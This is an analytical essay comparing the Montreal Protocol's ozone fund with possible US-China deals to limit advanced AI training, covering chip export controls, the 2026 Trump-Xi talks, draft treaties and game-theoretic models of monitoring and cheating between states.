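China's early costs (c) in the participation condition were so low in 2021 that it needed little or no payment (s) to come out ahead. When it demanded a fund in 1989, it was being asked to give up chemicals entirely, at a cost nobody could estimate. The difference could mean that China no longer needs to be paid, or that it expects to be paid later. Heister's objection to the original treaty's ten-year delay applies here too, since China could renegotiate when the limits become expensive.

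That point may come in 2035, when China's limit falls to 30 per cent below the baseline. The fund will need an estimated $600 million to $700 million for all developing countries in 2033–2035, according to allAfrica. If donors provide much less than that and China still makes the cut, that will be the first good evidence that China complies with expensive limits without being paid.

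## Offers made and proposed in exchange for AI limits

By early December 2026, no government had publicly offered China money or technology in return for limits on building or training advanced AI. The United States had sold China some powerful chips, but for other reasons, and the two governments had begun to talk about AI risks. Researchers and campaigners have proposed much more ambitious agreements. In some, China and the United States would run the system jointly; in others, China would have to meet the same standards as any other country.

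### Chip controls and the first sales

Companies train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialized chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. Chips would be an obvious offer to China in a bargain over AI. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful ones and much of the equipment for making them. The department said it wanted to keep the technology out of Chinese weapons and surveillance programmes.

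The United States set no conditions that China could meet to have the chip export controls lifted, so the controls gave China no reason to accept limits on AI and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Under the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, by contrast, a country can regain its trade by joining the treaty or by showing that it keeps to the limits.

Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers. The Commerce Department tightened its rules in October 2023 to cover the first of these, and in April 2025 it required a licence for another, the H20. That July the administration changed course and said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets to American manufacturers. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

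According to Lutnick, the United States traded chips for magnets, not limits on AI. He also wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, so he probably wasn't hoping that China would build less AI.

The next offer was larger. After a summit with Xi Jinping in late 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives the main terms, which took shape in January 2026:

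- US officials review each export application individually and attach security conditions.
- The chips, which come from a factory in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China and incur a 25 per cent tariff there.
- Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

None of the reported terms limits the AI that a buyer may build, for example by capping the size of the models it trains. The security conditions come closest, but their main purpose is to keep the chips away from China's military. The ozone fund's donors paid Chinese factories to change, whereas under these terms the US government collects a tariff on the chips that Chinese companies buy.

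### The chips Beijing kept out

*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that very few Nvidia H200 chips had reached China. In August Beijing began to admit some, deciding case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Another 600,000 or so were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

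Reuters' figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $31,000 each, the 2025 price of the older H100, that is roughly 77,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost almost $19 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales to China, or the estimate is too high. Both figures still suggest that Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government would let in.

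Chinese officials had also urged companies not to buy the H20, after regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to answer questions about possible security flaws in the chip. The government wants to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though the country's AI companies are short of computing power. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the result as a "paucity of orders" and said that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

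Selling China more chips would help Alibaba and Tencent but hurt the Chinese chipmakers that the government is trying to build up. This conflict resembles the split among China's ministries over joining the ozone treaty. The government, which would decide whether to accept limits on AI, might value chipmaking equipment more than finished chips, much as countries in the ozone talks wanted to make the substitute gases and not only buy them. The H200 permission covered only finished chips.

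Even these sales stopped in November 2026. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on the 17th that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

The United States also moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting time, in data centres abroad, on chips they can't import. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced a rule that it says is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on shipping the chips themselves (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, a data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for most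 sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy. The United States therefore tightened its chip controls during the AI talks, without using the controls to ask for anything.

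### What China offers to other countries

China entered the ozone talks in 1989 as a poor country asking for a fund, but on AI it presents itself as a country that gives help.

In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and for more assistance to developing countries. It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that plainly covers the chip controls. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by China, on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

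At an annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be headquartered in the city. He said China was willing to share its experience and products, especially with poorer countries. The government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published the same day, supports building data centres and computing power in developing countries and training people to use AI. It also calls for risk assessments and common safety standards, but it sets no limit on how capable AI systems may become.

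At the same 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world (Asia Times, 2026). These partnerships are partly commercial, since a country that builds its services on Chinese models and data centres is likely to remain a customer. They also give China supporters in any future negotiation.

Accepting payment to limit its own AI might embarrass China, which wants to lead other developing countries on AI, but it already receives money under the ozone treaty while dominating the industry that treaty regulates. In its public statements on AI, China has neither offered to limit training in return for aid nor refused to consider it. Its clearest demand is that other countries stop restricting its access to technology.

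### The summit talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expected to meet again in Miami in December.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the first meeting with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), the Washington think tank CSIS thought Beijing's broader aim was to buy time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. These views are compatible, because China could want AI talks for their own sake and also hope they would make new controls less likely.

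Before the September meeting, Chinese state media and commentators were more combative. They argued, according to Asia Times, that the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Much of this was for a domestic audience, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept, but it is consistent with the government's decision to keep most of the H200 chips out.

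The September meeting produced the first formal arrangements. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that the two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American side called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

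The same list includes a reciprocal tariff cut covering $30 billion of trade, but nothing on it makes tariffs or chips conditional on what either country does about AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

In public, Xi has sounded more willing than Trump to restrain AI. Xi urged safeguards in Washington while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They took similar positions in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's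 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Xi's words committed China to very little. The call for human control dates from his 2023 initiative and does not restrict how powerful a system China may build. In the ozone talks, China could ask for a fund in return for accepting limits. It could not do the same in 2026, because neither president was asking for limits on training.

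In the most specific commitment reported from Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua did not mention such an agreement in its account of the meeting. The agreement Bessent described would extend an understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment involved a payment, and neither would have required a large one, because military commanders have their own reasons for wanting to keep control of their weapons.

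### A ban that China would help to run

The most detailed draft treaty would go much further than either government has. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects that if anyone uses current methods to build AI far more capable than humans, it will cause human extinction.

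Their limits depend on how much computation developers use to train a system, which they count in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

- Nobody may train a system with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.

By the draft's estimate, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, four times the proposed ceiling. Chinese companies could keep using existing systems but could not train another on that scale. The agreement would also ban some research into better training methods, because better methods could produce more capable systems without more computation.

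To enforce the limits, member governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing systems and not training forbidden ones.

The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each could run its own checks on the other. Scher and colleagues write that both countries' strategic interests "must be accommodated" and acknowledge that the agreement would cede America's lead in AI. The end of that lead may be the largest benefit to China, which would give up the chance to overtake the United States but would no longer have to fear a rival with superintelligence.

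The draft's material incentives are only for other countries. They could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused to join could face economic sanctions. Members would also control exports of AI chips and the materials and equipment for making them. China is now the main target of such controls, but it would help the United States apply them to others.

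Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, addresses how the limits would end, which most drafts leave open. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with a ceiling like the one Scher and colleagues propose. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organization would specify the conditions for raising the ceiling. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken so far.

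Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, because their material incentives would be minor. He does not propose payments to strengthen those incentives.

Guerreschi, who heads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, is trying to persuade people close to Trump that the president should co-lead an AI treaty with China. The coalition is named after a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

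### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a story about how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would arrive in 2030. The group calls the story Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes the terms of a deal that the United States and China reach in 2029 to avoid a race. Development continues more slowly until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts. The two countries then pause development until 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train systems only in audited facilities. Researchers also have to work openly.

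Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote part of the plan, calls joint regulation with China the plan's "linchpin". In the story, the US government realizes it can't control events while the race continues. Each country's reward for slowing down is that the other slows down too. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to an arms control deal, in which each country gets time to make its systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners. China would co-lead, and neither account describes a payment to China as one of the main terms.

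The plan also offers something to countries outside the deal. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo proposes spreading AI and its benefits widely. World output could still double every year during the slowdown. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes the plan as recommending a deal "between all major world powers", with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and safely.

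If the plan's growth estimates are right, China would gain far more from sharing in the new technology than any fund could pay it. But most of these gains would come only if AI development went well, whereas the ozone fund paid for equipment within a few years. Semafor reports opposition from people who want AI to advance faster and who dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Anyone who holds that view would think a slowdown gives up progress for little benefit.

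Gan's paper suggests that money might enter such a deal through the cost of monitoring. In his model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries observe the pause, so a country that starts to cheat after two years has sixteen times the computing power it had at the start. It can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other country has less time to respond, so both must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Using assumptions taken largely from the AI Futures Project, Gan finds that the two countries could sustain an agreement for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning.

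The exact dates mean little because they depend on assumed values for each country's gains and losses, but the result suggests that subsidizing inspections could be more useful than compensating companies. In Gan's model, each country can pay for the monitoring out of what it gains from a lower risk of catastrophe, so neither has to pay the other.

### Audits, trade and shared benefits

A treaty could also allow development to continue unless it looked too dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional treaty of this kind. Developers who used more than a certain amount of computation to train a model would have to submit to audits of their models, their security against theft and their management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause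 development if the risks were unacceptable.

The pause is "conditional" because it depends on what the auditors find. The review's summary of the treaty includes no payment to any country. The review treats incentives as a separate process that a treaty needs, alongside auditing, verification, common standards and scientific consensus. China would be a regulated country and, if it joined the network, also a regulator. The review's list of countries with safety institutes includes the United States, Britain and Japan but not China, so China would need an equivalent body to share in the oversight.

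The proposals in the review differ widely in how much they would restrict. Their lowest thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some would also allow the most advanced work only in a joint international laboratory, such as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across all kinds of mental work). A joint laboratory could be a form of technology transfer if members shared its results, and China might prefer membership to a grant.

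*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes using access to trade as an incentive. An international organization would certify countries, not companies, as meeting agreed standards for overseeing AI. Members could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export specialized chips and other inputs to them.

This is much closer to the ozone treaty's trade ban than to its fund. It would also let a country regain access by changing its behaviour, which the American chip controls do not. China could earn certification like any other country, and would be neither a donor nor a recipient. The offer would be worth much more to China if the United States agreed to drop its existing chip controls once China qualified. Otherwise China could meet every standard and still be unable to buy the best chips.

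*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) comes closest to the idea of a fund. It considers three things that countries with advanced AI could share: resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and part of the money earned from AI. The reasons for sharing include economic development and giving poorer countries more control over the technology they use. Sharing could also strengthen partnerships on AI governance, which would make it somewhat like a side payment.

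The most likely recipients are poorer countries without advanced AI of their own. China already builds leading models and gives this kind of help to others, so it would more naturally be a contributor than a recipient. Such a fund could bring in dozens of countries without changing China's reasons for joining.

| Proposal | What it offers | To whom | Condition | China's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
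| Draft ban on superintelligence (2025) | Security and access to AI infrastructure | Mainly countries other than the United States and China | Joining the ban | Co-leads |
| Conditional safety treaty (2025) | Permission to continue development | Developers above a computation threshold | Passing audits | Regulated country, possibly also a regulator |
| Trade among certified countries (2023) | Access to markets and possibly chips | Any certified country | Meeting oversight standards | Certified on the same terms as others |
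| Benefit sharing (2025) | Computing power, AI access or money | Mainly poorer countries | Varies, and may include cooperation on governance | More likely to pay than to receive |
| Plan A (2026) | A matching slowdown, then wider access to AI | The United States and China, then other countries | Verified slowdown and open research | Co-leads |

### The ozone treaty as a precedent

Writers on AI agreements cite the Montreal Protocol, but often for something other than its fund. Gan lists it with nuclear arms treaties and the Paris climate agreement as evidence that rivals can agree to limit dangerous activities, and argues that each agreement relied on terms the parties could check. That is only partly true of the Montreal Protocol, whose reporting system missed illegal CFC-11 production in China.

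Finke looks at how countries can leave the ozone treaty and seven other agreements or pairs of agreements. None of them states specific criteria for ending the agreement altogether. The ozone treaty hardly needs any, because a company that has converted its factory to a substitute has no reason to go back to CFCs. Most proposals for AI limits are meant to last only until developers can make the technology safe. A country that paid China to accept such limits would be paying for a delay, and might have to keep paying until it ended.

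The ozone agreements also show how to build a treaty in stages. Governments signed a general convention in Vienna in 1985, agreed on limits two years later, and added the fund after that. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider this form for AI, with a broad agreement first and detailed protocols later. They warn that many such conventions have been ineffective, and recommend including firm obligations from the start on matters where countries already agree. Human control of weapons might be one such matter for the United States and China. Payments could then wait until governments agree on a limit expensive enough to need them.

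Villalobos and Maas also complain that proposals for new AI institutions often rest on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies" with existing ones. Governments may then copy an institution without the circumstances that made it work. An AI version of the Multilateral Fund would carry the same risk, since the original paid for known equipment in factories that could make or use a substitute.

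## Comparing the ozone bargain with an AI bargain, condition by condition

The ozone treaty's fund may be a weak precedent for an AI fund, even though some accounts give it most of the credit for the treaty's success. The blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) calls it the part of the treaty that "gets least attention and does the most work". But DeSombre described the ozone experience in 2000 as "remarkably particular", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ties the treaty's success to circumstances that may not recur: scientists agreed on the danger, industry had alternatives, and richer countries helped poorer ones with the cost. It adds that AI develops faster and has more immediate effects on competition between countries.

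The ozone payments rested on seven conditions, several of which the treaty met only in part.

| Condition | Ozone payments | AI limits |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of complying can be calculated | Yes, within a wide margin | For equipment, but not for lost opportunities |
| A substitute exists | Yes, for most uses | Existing AI systems, for some purposes |
| The recipient is not the payer's main rival | Commercial rivalry only | Not met between the United States and China |
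| The transfer does not add to the restricted capability | Mostly | Depends on the form of payment |
| Staying out carries a believable trade cost | Yes | Weak for China, stronger for smaller countries |
| Others can see breaches | Yes, but years late | Possible with inspections, but with little time to respond |
| Donors keep paying | Mostly, with delays | Untested |

### Pricing a limit on AI

The ozone fund could price a factory's conversion by multiplying kilograms of gas by a standard rate. Its assessors subtract any savings from the cost, and a company that stops training larger models saves a great deal on chips and electricity. In Gan's model of a pause, for example, stopping reduces each country's costs from 0.8 to 0.2, in arbitrary units. Under the fund's method, the incremental cost of stopping would therefore be negative. The company would still lose the profit from systems it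 never builds, but no auditor can check that figure.

Governments could instead copy the way the fund closed CFC factories. The committee based those payments mainly on lost revenue and bargained over a single sum. An AI fund could pay a fixed price for each chip that a company retired or put under seal. At the 2025 H100 price of $31,000, retiring 100,000 chips would cost $3.1 billion. Inspectors could count the chips, so donors would know what they had bought, but the chips' price would be a poor measure of what China was giving up.

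That one purchase would cost more than two-thirds of the $4.49 billion that the ozone fund approved for all developing countries in 35 years. Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude models, has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). This is about 200 times the fund's total.

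The comparison exaggerates the likely bill, because much of the spending is for services that a limit on training would still allow. But if Chinese developers together had commitments a tenth as large, and a limit cost them a tenth of that, the bill would be about $9 billion, or twice everything the ozone fund has approved. Large governments could afford this, so the sum alone would not rule out a deal.

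### What companies could use instead

A refrigerator maker that gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators. The nearest equivalent for AI is to keep using existing systems, which the draft ban by Scher and colleagues would allow. This may be a good substitute for a business that wants help with translation or programming, and companies could spend years finding new uses for the systems they have. But it would not satisfy a government that wants the most capable system before its rival gets one.

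A safe method of building more capable systems would be much closer to the CFC substitutes that the ozone treaty relied on. Dugoua finds that research on those substitutes increased sharply after the treaty was signed in 1987, which gives some reason to hope that limits on AI would encourage research into safe methods. Finke reviews several candidates, but none is ready. One would use mathematical proof to rule out harmful behaviour, which many developers treat as unachievable. Another would require a system to withstand determined attempts to misuse it. Finke describes a test by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a way to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

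### Paying a rival

Chinese refrigerators competed with Western ones, but they did not threaten any donor's security. AI is different because both governments publicly describe it as a contest in which one side's gain is partly the other's loss, as *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out. The participation condition therefore needs another term. A country joins if

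b + s + t ≥ c + r

where r is the value of the strategic position it gives up by accepting the limits. Suppose b is 10, c is 30 and there is no trade penalty. A payment of 20 would be enough if r were zero. If r is 60, the payment has to reach 80.

In the earlier example, donors gained 50 from the recipient's cuts, so they would refuse to pay 80. The United States would also gain whatever position China lost, so its willingness to pay 80 would depend on how much it valued that gain. If it valued the position at 60, as China does, its total gain would be 110, which would cover the payment. But the United States is already ahead, and a longer lead may be worth less to it than the loss is to China. If it valued the extra lead at 20, its total gain would be 70, and there would be no deal.

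The payment would also strengthen the country that the United States was trying to restrain. As an illustration, if the United States lost 5 in relative power for every 10 it paid China, a payment of 80 would leave it worse off by 120. Gan has to put a value on strategic control in his model, and he writes that no evidence guides the choice.

China would also have reason to refuse because it could not be sure how the United States would use its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem. The leading state knows whether it would abuse a decisive advantage, but its rival does not, and the rival must decide whether to attack first. Before the rival decides, the leader can signal its restraint. A large payment might serve as a signal, but only if a state that planned to dominate would find it too expensive. A state that expected to dominate the world might think 80 was worth paying.

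The payment could even go from China to the United States. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if an equal agreement doesn't attract the leading country, the country that is behind could offer it concessions. Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead.

But the leader may not need much persuading. The same paper finds that joining can be worthwhile even for a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race. Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leader, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe for everyone, it is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5, or 0.96, to the leader, slightly less than the agreement.

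### When both countries stop

The comparison so far assumes that only China stops. If both countries stop together, neither falls behind, so r shrinks towards zero. The benefit b also grows. In the ozone example, b excluded other countries' cuts because those cuts would happen whether or not the country joined. In a deal between two countries, each stops only if the other does, so each can count the other's restraint as a benefit of joining.

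Suppose China values American restraint at 30. With perfect checks, b rises to 40, which exceeds c, so China needs no payment. If China sees a one-in-four chance that the United States will cheat without being caught, the expected value of American restraint falls to 22.5. China also faces an expected loss of 15, a quarter of the 60 its strategic position is worth.

| Agreement | b | c | r | Payment China needs |
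|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only China stops | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Both stop, and neither can cheat unseen | 40 | 30 | 0 | None |
| Both stop, with a one-in-four chance of undetected American cheating | 32.5 | 30 | 15 | 12.5 |

In this example, China joins without payment if it puts the chance of undetected cheating at one in nine or less. Better inspections can therefore replace much of the payment.

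The value of r also depends on what winning or losing the race would mean. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence could lead to war, which makes a lead less valuable than it looks. It cites a war game in which countries regularly attacked when they were behind. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between racing and pausing. One possible outcome is a "safe loss", in which a state's rival wins but leaves it unharmed. A government that expects a safe loss gives up less by stopping, while one that expects conquest will put r very high. Both papers conclude that states could have good reasons of their own to hold back, but this will persuade a government only if it takes the danger of war or of losing control of AI seriously.

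### Forms of payment that add little capability

The equipment that the ozone fund bought for making CFC-free foam could not make CFCs. However, China put some of the fund's money into a plant for HFC-134a, a gas that the parties later limited too. With AI, the equipment for permitted and restricted uses is hardly separate at all, because many of the chips that run existing systems can also train new ones.

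Paying China in cash would avoid giving it chips directly, but China could spend the money on more chips. China's AI companies are also not obviously short of cash. In one quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion of licensed chips, more than the ozone fund has ever approved for China.

One alternative is access to finished AI services. An American company could let Chinese customers use a system over the internet while keeping the chips and the trained model, and could cut off access if China broke the agreement. But a system that can write software and help with experiments can also help researchers build its successor, and Chinese developers could learn from its answers. Beijing might be even less willing to accept this offer than Washington would be to make it. China has kept out most of the H200 chips to avoid depending on American suppliers, and a service is easier to withdraw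 than a chip.

Safety tools are a more promising form of payment. Methods for testing a system or spotting misuse add relatively little to its power, and the United States would benefit if Chinese developers used them. Some safety techniques do make a system more useful, such as those that make it follow instructions reliably. The main drawback is that the tools may not be worth much to China, especially if researchers publish similar ones for free.

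Monitored computing would give Chinese companies time on powerful chips in data centres where inspectors could check what they were running. Finke describes a stronger version in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. This would make a payment in computing power much safer for the donor. The obstacle is trust, because China questioned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the H20 and would hardly welcome a chip designed to let a foreign government switch it off. It might accept the arrangement if it held a key to American chips as well.

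International agencies already offer help in exchange for restraint. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security agreements and found that two of the bodies involved support peaceful uses of the technology they police. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps members with nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) helps with chemistry. Both also send inspectors, which reduces the risk that a member will turn the help to military use. This model suits countries that want a technology they lack, so it fits China less well than most.

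### The cost of staying out

Unlike the ozone treaty's trade ban, the American chip controls apply to China whatever it does about AI. Refusing an agreement would therefore bring no further penalty, and t is close to zero. The United States could change this by promising to lift the controls once China complied. But that would mean offering chips again, and China's reluctance to import the H200 suggests the promise would be worth less than American officials might expect. Access to chipmaking equipment might be worth more to China, but would add even more to its capability.

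A wider ban would put more pressure on China. Trager and colleagues proposed letting members refuse goods made with AI from countries that had not met agreed standards. China exports so much that its losses could be substantial. But customs officers can't tell by looking at a product whether AI helped design it. Members of the ozone treaty faced a similar problem with electronics cleaned with CFCs, and agreed only to study whether a ban was feasible. China could also retaliate, for example by withholding rare-earth magnets, so the threat of a ban would be less credible than the one it faced in 1991.

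Trade pressure would work better on other countries once China and the United States had both joined. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide register of AI chips, quotas on making them and sanctions for acquiring them without permission. Its model is the treaty against chemical weapons.

The two countries could also pay others to join. China could help finance the scheme and share control of it, which would suit its wish to lead developing countries on AI. Neither would be paying its main rival, and most recipients would give up little. The ozone fund's first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries cost only $174.5 million in total.

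Paying third countries could make China's own restraint less risky, though it would not compensate China for that restraint. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up with the members. If payments and trade pressure prevented this, China and the United States would both lose less by stopping, and r would fall for both. Each would also be tempted to let the other pay, as donors were under the ozone treaty, but with only two main donors it would be obvious who had not paid.

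### Detecting a breach in time

Scientists took about five years to report the return of CFC-11, but they didn't need China's permission because the gas drifted to South Korea. A training run leaves no such trace in the air. Large data centres are hard to hide, but confirming what their chips are doing requires records, inspectors or equipment inside the building.

Governments have accepted this kind of intrusion before. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors kept a round-the-clock presence at certain sites and searched vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues also note that the United States rejected one plan for checking that convention because it feared exposing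 commercial secrets. AI companies would raise the same objection. Even air monitoring can be sensitive. At the November 2026 ozone meeting, possible hosts of new stations worried about legal liability and control of their data, according to EcoPortal.

The parties to an AI agreement would also have much less time to catch a cheat. In Gan's model, a follower is six months behind a leader when both stop improving their systems, though they continue safety research. If the follower then cheats, it needs 12 months to catch up with the stopped leader. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

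The leader therefore starts with 12 months to respond, and that time shrinks as computing power grows during the pause, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In his example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, but falls back to 1.0 if the other side catches it and resumes development. If q is the chance of being caught, cheating is not worthwhile when

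2.5 ≥ 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q)

which means that q must be at least 32 per cent. Inspectors have to reach that probability before the response time runs out, so a shorter time requires more intensive monitoring. Gan measures the intensity as m, the average number of times a month that monitoring would uncover a secret programme. The requirement is

m ≥ 0.383 / response time in months

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. A country will pay no more than it gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5. This gives the participation bound:

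m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

The agreement can hold only while the monitoring it needs is below this bound.

| Months into the pause | Response time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, when the response time has fallen to 6.89 months, cooperating is worth less than the 1.0 that each country would get from racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would be willing to pay for them.

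Deterrence provides only weak protection in this model, because a government that cheated despite a 32 per cent chance of being caught would succeed about two times in three. A cautious government would want a much higher chance of catching cheaters, and the agreement would then become too expensive sooner.

The date also depends on assumptions that may not hold for the United States and China:

- Gan assumes that the victim can respond as soon as it finds out. If it needs two months to restart development, the agreement stops holding after 10.9 months.
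- He gives both countries an equal share of control if they race. If the leader expects 55 per cent, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the limit moves to month 10.8. A payment to the follower, made only while it complied, could help in this case.
- The follower has much less computing power than the leader. If it had as much but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the assumed monitoring cost.
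- Being overtaken during the pause counts as a decisive defeat. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first.
- Countries pay for monitoring but lose nothing by revealing secrets to inspectors. If openness itself is costly, they will accept less of it.

Another argument against paying China in chips, based on the comparison with a better-equipped follower, is that it would shorten the time the United States had to respond. Access to American AI services could also shorten it by helping Chinese developers learn faster. In Gan's simplest formula, doubling the rate of learning cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.

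Sharing safety research has the opposite effect. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can confirm it, cooperation becomes less dangerous and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, this moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. So safety tools may be useful in a bargain even if China would not accept them as full payment.

An agreement could change the growth in computing power more directly than it could change the other assumptions. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would stop holding after 10.9 months. Production quotas on chips would slow the growth and give both countries more time, but they would raise the cost of joining for chipmakers.

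### Donors and the length of the agreement

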